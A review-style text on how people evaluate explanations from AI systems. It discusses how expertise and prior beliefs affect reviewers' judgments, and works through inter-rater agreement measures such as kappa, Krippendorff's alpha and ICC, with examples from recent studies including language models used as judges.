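Suppose the bank wants someone to check Alex's letter before sending it. A data scientist there knows how SHAP works but has never refused anyone credit. A veteran loan officer has seen thousands of applicants but doesn't know what a SHAP value is. Their manager decided last week that Alex is a bad risk and will read the chart with that in mind. The data scientist and the loan officer both count as experts, but they would catch different mistakes in the letter. Asking reviewers for their job titles would not reveal the manager's opinion of Alex.

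*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of AI from knowledge of the domain, the subject the model is about. Domain experts can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single cases and care more about how the model works overall. People who know AI want details of how developers trained and tested the model. Both kinds of knowledge differ from a prior belief, which is a view of the case that the reader held before seeing the explanation. Both experts and novices have prior beliefs.

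### Three robots with identical behaviour

To study knowledge of AI, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, asked people to imagine that they were space explorers trapped under a dome on another planet. Their only food lay beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and they depended on robots to fetch it. Participants watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. All three robots performed identical sequences of actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

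- Robot A gave reasons in everyday language, as a person might when talking through a task. A neural network trained on human explanations produced the sentences.
- Robot B announced each action, for example "I will move right", and gave no reason.
- Robot C displayed numbers without any labels.

The numbers came from Q-learning, the algorithm that controlled all three robots. In each situation, the agent learns a value for each action, which estimates how much future reward the action will bring. The trained agent then takes the action with the highest value. If the values were 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 (invented figures), it would take the second action. The values rank the actions but don't show why the agent came to prefer one. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each number belonged to.

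One group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course who had already taken exams on this kind of algorithm. The other was 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Everyone ranked the robots from first to third on five dimensions and wrote a reason for each ranking.

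Robot A ranked highest overall, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked it. Across all participants, its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of Robot B, whose odds were 2.66 times those of Robot C. The groups differed in how they ranked Robots B and C. The table shows the odds that people without AI knowledge ranked a robot higher, divided by the same odds for the students. A figure above 1 means the robot tended to rank higher among people without AI knowledge than among the students.

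| Dimension | Robot B (announced actions) | Robot C (numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| Understandability | 3.09 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in its ability | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Intelligence | 1.96 | 0.65 (not significant) |
| Friendliness | 2.83 | 0.44 (not significant) |

The two groups differed most on understandability, where the students' odds of ranking Robot C higher were almost nine times those of people without AI knowledge. The students still found Robot B easier to understand than Robot C, but they ranked Robot C as more intelligent. People without AI knowledge had no significant preference among the three robots on intelligence, but they preferred Robot B to Robot C on every other dimension.

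Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers and that the students had more of it. The evidence for this difference is weaker for judgments of intelligence, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked Robot C. They differed over Robot B, which the students ranked lower. The study also required people to rank the robots' intelligence without ties, even though all three ran the same algorithm and did the same things, so the right answer was a three-way tie.

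### The same impression for different reasons

In their written reasons, many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work, and inferred that the robot was logical and would probably succeed. They often admitted that they could not follow the numbers. A few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value, and even fewer guessed that the values were related to rewards. In the other group, some people were impressed because they could not understand the numbers, and one participant called the robot intelligent for that reason. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

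Ehsan and colleagues first explain these reactions by heuristics, or mental shortcuts. They draw on dual-process theory, which holds that people rely mostly on fast, automatic thinking rather than slow, deliberate thinking. The students associated mathematics with logic, a shortcut that had probably served them well many times in their courses. The other group took incomprehensibility as a sign of superior intelligence. Both groups would give the same favourable verdict on a rating scale, but a lesson on what Q-values leave out would address only the students' mistake.

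Their other mechanism is appropriation, which means using a thing in ways its designers did not intend. The researchers had included Robots B and C as baselines that explained nothing, but participants found uses for both. Students thought the numbers would help them debug the robot if it failed. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one of them wrote. People without AI knowledge wanted confirmation that the robot was working normally, and Robot B provided it by announcing a move to the right and then moving right. Some also thought its short, businesslike sentences sounded confident.

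Both uses make some sense. Comparing a machine's announcements with its actions is a reasonable check, but it could never fail here because the software triggered each announcement from the action itself. If the Q-values were labelled, an engineer could use them to predict the robot's next move, but would still not know why the robot had learned a bad value.

The researchers inferred the two mechanisms from what people wrote and did not test them separately. They also could not randomly assign who knew about AI, and undergraduates at a research university may differ from Mechanical Turk workers in other ways, such as their ease with mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that the groups judged the same explanations differently, but not that the AI course caused the difference.

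### Data scientists who misread their own tools

Working data scientists have more practice than students, and they use explanation tools in their jobs. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how well they used two such tools, the SHAP software and a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see everything the model does by looking at the curves.

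The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted six of these problems in a 1994 US census dataset on income or in questions about it. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

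Eleven other data scientists explored the data and the model with one of the tools. They noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of them questioned the spike at 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Yet the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

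In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine learning experience studied charts from one of the tools and described what the axes meant. On every chart, one axis showed a score for a feature's contribution. Only 5.6% described this axis accurately on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so on the charts for a single feature and for the whole model. About half did not understand the axis at all, and often took the scores to be the model's predictions. The marking was strict, since answers that merely repeated the axis title counted as superficial.

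About half of the respondents unknowingly received manipulated charts. The researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, which made the charts unfaithful but didn't change the model. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others but no less confidence in the explanations, in effect blaming the model for a fault in the charts. Both groups considered the model about equally ready for deployment.

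Experience helped in some ways. People who had used machine learning for longer read values from the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But the effect on confidence in the explanations was small, with a correlation of −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Kaur and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance. Some respondents also went against the trend. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in a manipulated chart.

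Technical training thus made people better at looking up a value, but rarely helped them understand what it meant. More recent evidence suggests that knowledge of AI also makes people more cautious. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their minds. When their first choice was right and the suggestion was wrong, the suggestion misled 32.3% of people with AI experience and 40.2% of people without it. When their first choice was wrong and the suggestion was right, 47.1% of the experienced group switched, compared with 51.0% of the others. The experienced group was mostly more reluctant to follow the system in general, and only slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

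The format mattered mainly to people without AI experience. When the system was right and gave a text explanation, 76.7% of them accepted its correction, compared with 51.1% of those with experience. For bar charts, the figures were 72.6% and 53.0%. An organisation that tests explanations only on its own engineers could therefore underestimate how persuasive they will be to customers.

Familiarity with explanation methods can also help people connect different displays. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a small evaluation of a tool that shows feature attributions next to rules extracted from the model. Participants with a background in explainable AI could relate the two, while a data expert from meteorology found the link less intuitive. That is only one person, but the difficulty is consistent with the interviews in which lay readers could not tell how an ICE curve and an attribution chart were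 related. People who know more may also be more critical. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more favourably than experts did, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

### Knowledge of the subject

A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks may still see that an explanation misdescribes a mole. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of readers with and without medical training, with experiments involving 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians.

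The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI system classified ten of them correctly. Each participant saw the system's predictions in one of four formats. The figures show by how many percentage points the participants' accuracy changed with the system's help.

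| What accompanied the prediction | System right | System wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap of the regions that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It did better overall because the system was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate system, the written explanation would be worse than the bare prediction at accuracies below about 58%.

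The wrong explanations usually contained some truth. In one case the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model supported the mistake by correctly pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader would have to know how irregular a harmless mole can be to see that the argument was weak, and few lay people know this.

The physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph from hundreds of skin diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the system's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them more than any explanation did. Xu and colleagues report that the written explanations did not mislead experienced physicians the way they had misled lay people.

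Medical knowledge probably explains part of this resilience, but Xu and colleagues point out that the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Physicians also started at only 11.5%, so they could not lose 21 points when the system was wrong, as lay people, who started at about 70%, could. The researchers therefore recruited 320 medical students for the physicians' task, which allows a fairer comparison. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news page about the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, says the effect fades sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

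Other research has not found a consistent advantage for experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of AI assistance with or without explanations, counts nine studies in which experts and non-experts improved by similar amounts, six in which non-experts improved more and two in which experts improved more. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with the help of AI explanations, and regular news readers did not reach clearly better final answers than others. The explanations made every group more confident, even when the system's answer differed from the reference label. However, following the news is a modest kind of expertise and may not help much in judging whether an article is biased.

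Subject knowledge may also make an explanation unnecessary. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people found an explanation of the system's verdict more useful than no explanation only if they had never come across the claim before. Apart from this, familiarity did not affect how they judged the explanations or how often they agreed with the system. Participants had full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

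People with the same professional training can also disagree. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts used the European Union's data protection law to assess explanations of an automated decision. One thought a SHAP chart made the model understandable, while two others thought it could mislead people. Another participant suggested that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since they would know where to inquire further. A lawyer's verdict, like those of the bank's two employees, may depend on what the customer needs the chart for.

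Doctors in the same specialty also respond differently to explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with an AI system's predictions, and later diagnose them again with explanations as well. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. With only 16 images, one changed answer moves a person's score by several points, so some of these changes must be due to chance.

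### Ten clinicians, ten responses

The same pattern appears in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), which recorded more about each participant. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated how far along a pregnancy was from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. They did this in three stages at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and its explanation in the third. The explanation used heatmaps and boxes to match parts of the image with parts of training images, on the reasoning that a fetus that looks like another 30-week fetus is probably about 30 weeks old.

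The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days with explanations, but this second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The researchers used a test for independent groups, although the same ten people took part in every stage. A paired test on the ten individual changes suits the design better, but its p-value of about 0.35 is not significant either. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

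Explanations reduced the error of six clinicians, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. Reliance on the model also varied. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of the images before the explanations and 98% after them. Another went from 97% to 69% and commented that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

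Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

In the second stage, the clinicians' average weight of advice was 0.65, equivalent to first saying 200 days, seeing a model estimate of 220 and settling on 213. It rose to 0.71 with explanations, but neither this change nor the change in their trust in the model was significant. After the experiment, however, their average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5, even though their estimates had become much more accurate.

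The researchers looked for characteristics that could have identified in advance which clinicians would benefit. Age, clinical experience, previous experience with AI and opinions about AI did not predict the change in error. Only opinions about the explanations, collected after the third stage, did. The more helpful clinicians found the explanations, the more their error tended to fall (r = −0.74). But the clinician whose error rose most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion, and another, who improved by 2.8 days, said the explanations had not really influenced the estimates.

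The failure to find a predictor is weak evidence that none exists. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. The clinicians also had similar jobs, and none was an expert at this task. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye.

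The fixed order of the stages is another limitation. Everyone saw the explanations last, after two rounds of estimates, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the changes. No control group repeated the second stage without explanations, so it is unclear how much individual scores would have varied anyway. A change of a day or two is therefore weak evidence that the explanations had an effect, though chance is a less likely explanation for the larger swings in reliance.

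### What the reader already believed

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some of their ten clinicians, none of whom had used heatmaps before, lost trust because the explanations did not match their own way of judging an image. One complained that the heatmaps highlighted areas that nobody can analyse with the naked eye. If they are right, readers compare an explanation with the reasons they would have given, so two equally trained readers who look for different things will reach different verdicts.

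An earlier experiment with 116 clinicians supports the idea. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations did not make the clinicians' diagnoses more accurate, but they increased trust in the system. Trust rose with the overlap between the clinician's explanation and the machine's. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes similar results for advice without explanations. Mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw an AI recommendation. They found the recommendation more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

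A competent doctor's diagnosis is itself evidence, so it is reasonable for the doctor to have more confidence in a recommendation that agrees with it. Such results can look like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks, even when the doctor is using good judgement. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often the reader's first view was right and whether the reader gave it more weight than that record justified. Prior opinions do not always have a visible effect. In *The explanation makes sense*, participants' political leanings had little influence on how they labelled news articles.

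Beliefs about the world can also help a reader notice that something is wrong. When Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names, respondents became more doubtful about the model, presumably because some of the supposedly important features looked implausible. Others found a way to make sense of what they saw. One respondent looked at manipulated charts and decided that a college education, a full-time job and a spouse indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". The respondent was supposed to be judging the model, but had judged a reasonable claim about incomes instead.

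Judging a machine's explanation by how much it overlaps with a doctor's reasons has the same weakness. Chanda and colleagues note that the developers of the earlier melanoma system trained it on explanations written by dermatologists. The system therefore learned to give the kinds of reasons dermatologists give, so a dermatologist who recognises them learns little about whether they drove the diagnosis.

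## How far reviewers agree when they rate the same explanation

Suppose the bank asks nine people to rate Alex's letter from 1 to 5 and gets scores between 2 and 5. Some raters may be strict, some may want different things from the letter, and some may have more or less guessed. Researchers summarise such spreads with measures of inter-rater agreement. Agreement is usually low in studies of AI explanations, but what a low figure means depends on the measure and on the explanations.

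### What the measures count

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same rating. Some researchers also report how often two ratings are within one point of each other. Both figures are easy to read, but reviewers who never looked at the explanations would also agree fairly often, especially if they all tend to give 4s.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two reviewers:

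kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would match if each kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. Basic kappa counts all disagreements equally, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two reviewers.

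Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of reviewers, handles missing ratings, and can give large differences between ratings more weight than small ones, for instance by squaring the differences. By convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

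The intraclass correlation splits the variation in the ratings by its source. The version that most concerns us is ICC(2,1):

ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + reviewer variance + residual variance)

Item variance measures how much the explanations differ in the ratings they tend to receive, and reviewer variance measures how much the reviewers differ in harshness. Residual variance is the rest, including differences in how reviewers rank the explanations and plain inconsistency. In ICC(2,1), the "2" means that the reviewers are treated as a sample from a larger pool, and the "1" means that the figure applies to a single reviewer's rating. ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k reviewers' ratings and is higher because averaging partly cancels out individual differences.

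### Two pairs of reviewers

Two invented pairs of bank employees show how far these measures can diverge. Each pair rates four explanations.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's ratings | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 5, 4 |
| The other's ratings | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 3, 4 |
| Identical ratings | 0% | 50% |
| Ratings within one point | 100% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.71 | −0.52 |
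| ICC(2,1) | 0.77 | −0.36 |

The reviewers in pair A never give an explanation the same rating, but they agree completely about which explanations are better and by how much. The average ratings of the four explanations are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.67. The reviewers' own averages are 3.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 0.5. There is no residual variance, because one reviewer always rates exactly one point above the other. The ICC is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77.

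Pair B has higher raw agreement, with identical ratings for half of the explanations and ratings within a point for three quarters. But the average ratings of the four explanations barely differ (3.5, 4, 4 and 4), and the gap between the reviewers varies (1, 0, 2, 0). The residual variance is 0.46. Since each explanation's average rests on two ratings, inconsistency alone would produce a variance of about 0.23 between the averages. The actual variance is only 0.06, so the estimated item variance is −0.17. A true variance cannot be negative, but an estimate can, and here it means that the ratings show no sign of a shared view about which explanations are better. Reviewer variance is 0.17, so the ICC is −0.17 / (−0.17 + 0.17 + 0.46), or about −0.36.

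Kappa is higher for pair B, and the ICC is higher for pair A. If the bank wants to pick the best of four letters, pair A is far more useful. But if it returns any letter rated below 3 to its author, pair A's difference in harshness is a problem, because one reviewer would return one letter and the other would return two.

### Harshness, ranking and near-equal quality

Pair A's ICC is below 1 only because one reviewer is harsher than the other, which is easy to correct by subtracting each reviewer's own average. Rank correlations are not affected by this difference.

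Reviewers can also rank the explanations differently. If one reviewer scores four explanations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 5, 4, 3 and 2, they are equally harsh on average but rank the explanations in the opposite order. Shifting or stretching one reviewer's scale would not make their scores agree.

Agreement can also be low because the explanations are about equally good. Suppose the reviewers are equally harsh and their ratings have a residual variance of 0.5. If the explanations range from terrible to excellent, with an item variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If the same people rate similar explanations with an item variance of 0.05, the ICC drops to 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09, even though they are just as careful. This matters for studies of a single explanation method, because the explanations all come from the same software and may be similar in quality.

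### Nine reviewers and an ICC of 0.06

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2026), Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues collected statistics about the internal units of neural networks into structured records called Manifestation Units. A language model then used the records to answer questions in plain text, such as which units respond to dogs. Nine people rated answers about a network that generates faces, and nine rated answers about a network that classifies small photographs. They scored seven qualities, including faithfulness, usefulness and coherence, from 1 to 5.

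| | Face generator | Photo classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 315 | 297 |
| Average rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Beginners' average | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Experts' average | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Identical ratings | 32% | 32% |
| Ratings within one point | 78% | 76% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.066 | 0.060 |

Chouman and colleagues acknowledge that an ICC this low is poor, but argue that it arises because some reviewers rate consistently more harshly than others. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, by 0.41 points for one network and 0.65 for the other. If so, the reviewers would resemble pair A, whose ratings differ in level but follow the same order.

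The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much harshness contributes to disagreement. For the face generator, 46% of paired ratings differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared difference between two reviewers was at least 0.46 × 1 + 0.22 × 4 = 1.34. A constant gap of 0.41 points would contribute 0.41² = 0.17, or 13% of that. For the photo classifier, the same calculation gives 30%. Both figures are for a beginner paired with an expert, where the gap is widest. Individuals within each group surely differ in harshness too, but even if harshness made up 30% of all the variance among the nine reviewers, removing it would raise the ICC only from 0.066 to 0.066 / 0.70, or about 0.09. Harshness would have to account for more than 83% of the variance for its removal to raise the ICC to 0.40, the level below which reliability is considered poor by a common rule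 of thumb.

The share of ratings within one point, 76% to 78%, is no higher than chance could produce, though the researchers also point to it as strong practical agreement. If two people ignored the answers and gave a 5 on 30% of occasions, a 4 on 45%, a 3 on 20% and a 2 on 5%, their average rating would be 4.0, like that of the real reviewers. They would give identical ratings 33.5% of the time and be within one point 80.5% of the time, both slightly more often than the real reviewers. Fleiss' kappa was just below zero for both networks, which also indicates agreement no better than chance.

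Their remaining argument is that reviewers agreed on relative quality. They base this on Kendall's W, which is 1 when everybody produces the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. W was low, at 0.26 for the face generator and 0.08 for the photo classifier. It also compares how reviewers ranked the seven qualities, for example whether they gave higher marks for coherence than for usefulness. Reviewers could agree on that and still disagree about which answers were good.

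Some reviewers rated more harshly than others, but this explains little of the low ICC. A more likely explanation is that the answers were nearly equal in quality, because one system wrote them all from similar records and most ratings were high. Reviewers may also have ranked the answers differently. The figures cannot separate these two explanations, but including a few deliberately bad answers would have helped. If reviewers had spotted those reliably, the low agreement on the rest would be much less worrying.

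### Film recommendations and greenhouse heating

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) provides rankings from a larger study of lay people. The study used a recommender that finds films by following links between films, genres, people and viewers. A language model then turned the result into a short text for the viewer. In different conditions, the language model received, for example, the path of links that led to the film, the viewer's history, or neither. The 216 participants rated texts from five of these conditions on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation".

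Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five conditions. The average rank correlation between two participants was only 0.08 to 0.24, whereas people who differed mainly in how harshly they rated would have ranked the texts in a similar order. Each person saw eight of the twenty texts in a condition, so two people had only about three in common, and the correlation for any one pair means little. The average over all pairs is more dependable, and it was small but reliably above zero.

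The researchers had also chosen some texts because language models rated them consistently and others because the models' ratings varied. People disagreed about both kinds, with an alpha of 0.08 for the consistently rated texts and 0.04 for the most variable ones, so the disagreement was not due to the texts that models rated inconsistently. Similar quality could still explain part of it, since all twenty texts in a condition came from the same prompt. Participants also had to imagine another person's taste, because the recommendations were meant for someone else.

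Experts can disagree too. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) generated explanations for automatic controllers that act on forecasts. One explanation was that a greenhouse's controller turned on the heating at 7:45, when it was still 21.9 °C inside, because the temperature would otherwise have fallen to 17.5 °C by 10:30. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated such explanations. Alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. Agreement was lowest on accuracy, even though one would most expect experts to agree on it, because an explanation of a controller is either technically correct or not.

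Naagarajan and colleagues respond that the experts agreed better on relative quality. In direct comparisons, the experts preferred the new explanations to those from SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, in 62% to 71% of cases. These percentages show that the new method was more popular, but not how often the experts agreed with each other. If each judgment independently had a 68% chance of favouring the new method, two experts would make the same choice with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or 56%, barely above the 50% expected if they chose at random. The real experts may have agreed more often, for instance if the new method was clearly better in some scenarios and worse in others, but we can't tell from the overall percentages.

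Some experts may have interpreted the rating questions differently. Sun (2026) distinguishes plausibility, utility and faithfulness in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes work on explaining fact-checking verdicts. An explanation of why a claim is false can be easy to follow but useless to someone who wants to check the claim, and reviewers may weigh these qualities differently.

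### Do computed metrics match the ratings?

Scoring explanations with a formula would avoid the disagreement between reviewers. Developers of counterfactual explanations already use formulas routinely. For example, they count how many features an explanation changes, assuming that people prefer fewer changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such metrics against the ratings of 167 people. The 85 explanations concerned poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

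Individual reviewers agreed little here too, although the paper gives no coefficient. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variance in answers to the five questions, so asking about several qualities evidently did not make people judge them separately. The researchers therefore averaged the five answers into one score per explanation.

Only one metric correlated significantly with this score across all 85 explanations. That metric, called the trust score, compares the altered case's distance from training examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes, and does not measure people's trust. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six metrics, including the number of changed features, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

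Noise in the ratings explains part of this, since no metric can closely match an average that would change with a new set of reviewers. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5 (an invented figure), even a perfect metric would correlate with them at only about 0.71. But correcting for that unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.1 only to 0.14, which is still weak.

Within single topics, some correlations were much stronger, but their signs differed. For mushrooms, several measures of how much an explanation changed correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, detail or the overall score. For obesity, three other metrics correlated positively, and for heart disease there was no pattern. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. However, the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely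 no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, the preferences were the opposite. The conclusion that no metric works across topics holds either way.

Combining the metrics did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and even the best kind did worse, on average, than predicting the mean rating for every explanation. However, with only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could detect only strong relationships within a topic, so it could have missed a metric with a moderate but useful connection to people's ratings.

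### Reviewers of human reasoning

Agreement can also be low when the explanations are not about AI. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed a forecasting tournament in which people estimated the probability of political and economic events and wrote down their reasons. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of these rationales from 1 to 5. Conditions favoured agreement, because the raters had made forecasts on the same questions and shared a checklist of sound practices, such as comparing a case with similar past cases. Yet among the 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common, the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33.

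When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.12. These figures imply that raters would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance alone.

Forecasts also have outcomes, so the researchers could check whether the ratings tracked accuracy. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast, although a single outcome depends so much on luck that no measure could predict it very well. The rating's correlation with the rationale's length (the square root of its word count) was 0.62, yet length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Raters tended to reward good habits and penalise bad ones, but they gave far too much weight to length and almost none to extreme confidence, which was a sign of lower accuracy.

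Human ratings did better in a second dataset, where people rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the 0.16 for a score that the researchers had built from a language model's analysis of the text.

Agreement is clearly higher when people mark evidence than when they grade it. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two collections of social media posts in which people had highlighted the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Alpha for the highlighting was 0.49 in an English collection with three annotators per post and 0.62 in a Portuguese one with two experts. These people were producing explanations rather than reviewing them, so the figures are not a benchmark for ratings.

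| Study | Task | People | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouman and colleagues | Rate answers about a network's internal units | 9 per network | ICC 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | Rate explanations of film recommendations | 216 lay people | alpha 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Naagarajan and colleagues | Rate explanations of controllers | 7 experts | alpha 0.12 to 0.26 |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Rate counterfactual explanations | 167 lay people | "low", without a figure |
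| Karvetski and colleagues | Rate human forecasters' rationales | 850 pairs of forecasters | kappa 0.24 |
| Muscato and colleagues | Highlight the words that make a post hateful or offensive | 3 annotators or 2 experts per post | alpha 0.49 and 0.62 |

Pairs A and B showed that the coefficients are not interchangeable, so the table shows only that agreement was low for the ratings and moderate for the highlighting.

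### Language models as judges

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five from large technology companies said that automated judges, rather than human reviewers, were almost always the default for evaluating generated text. These judges are usually language models that receive the explanation and a list of criteria. The interviewees liked the speed but found the scores hard to interpret. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." This is a weak test when reviewers agree as little as they did in the studies above, because a colleague who judged the explanation differently could reject the same score.

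Wardatzky and colleagues gave the film explanations to 14 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models resembled pair A much more than the human participants did. The models' alpha was below 0.67 for every statement and condition, and some models were consistently more generous than others, but the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.66. Differences in harshness explain a good deal of the disagreement among these models, though they explained little of it among people.

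The model closest to the human ratings reached an alpha of 0.45 and a rank correlation of 0.41 with them. That is higher than the agreement between individual people, which would be expected if the model was compared with people's average ratings, because averaging cancels out personal quirks. Models with at least 120 billion parameters tended to match people better than small ones. People and models ranked the same condition last out of five, but they ranked different conditions first.

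Some of this similarity reflects shared weaknesses. The lowest-ranked texts were typically single sentences based on the actual path of links that led to the film. People's favourites came from a prompt that contained neither this path nor the viewer's history, so the language model made up the viewer's preferences. People and models both gave higher ratings to longer texts (correlations of 0.46 and 0.51, respectively) and to texts that were harder to read. A model that reproduces human ratings therefore also reproduces a preference for long, confident and possibly invented explanations.

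People and models disagreed about whether an explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation. People gave this statement the highest average rating of all six, 3.78, while the models' average was below 3. People's ratings of this statement followed their general opinion of the text, but the models' ratings did not. The models' ratings were arguably more sensible, because an invented viewing history does not help anyone find errors.

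A language model may also rate the same explanation differently from one run to the next. The researchers ran each model five times at a setting that allows some randomness. Three models gave identical ratings in over 70% of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half, and the least consistent did so in only 16%.

Two models can differ more from each other than either does from human reviewers. In the study of network units, Claude Opus rated the faithfulness of the answers about the face generator at 4.74 and GPT-5.1 at 3.94, while the human average was 4.03. Chouman and colleagues describe the models' higher overall scores as optimism, but nobody established how good the answers were, so the people may equally have been too strict.

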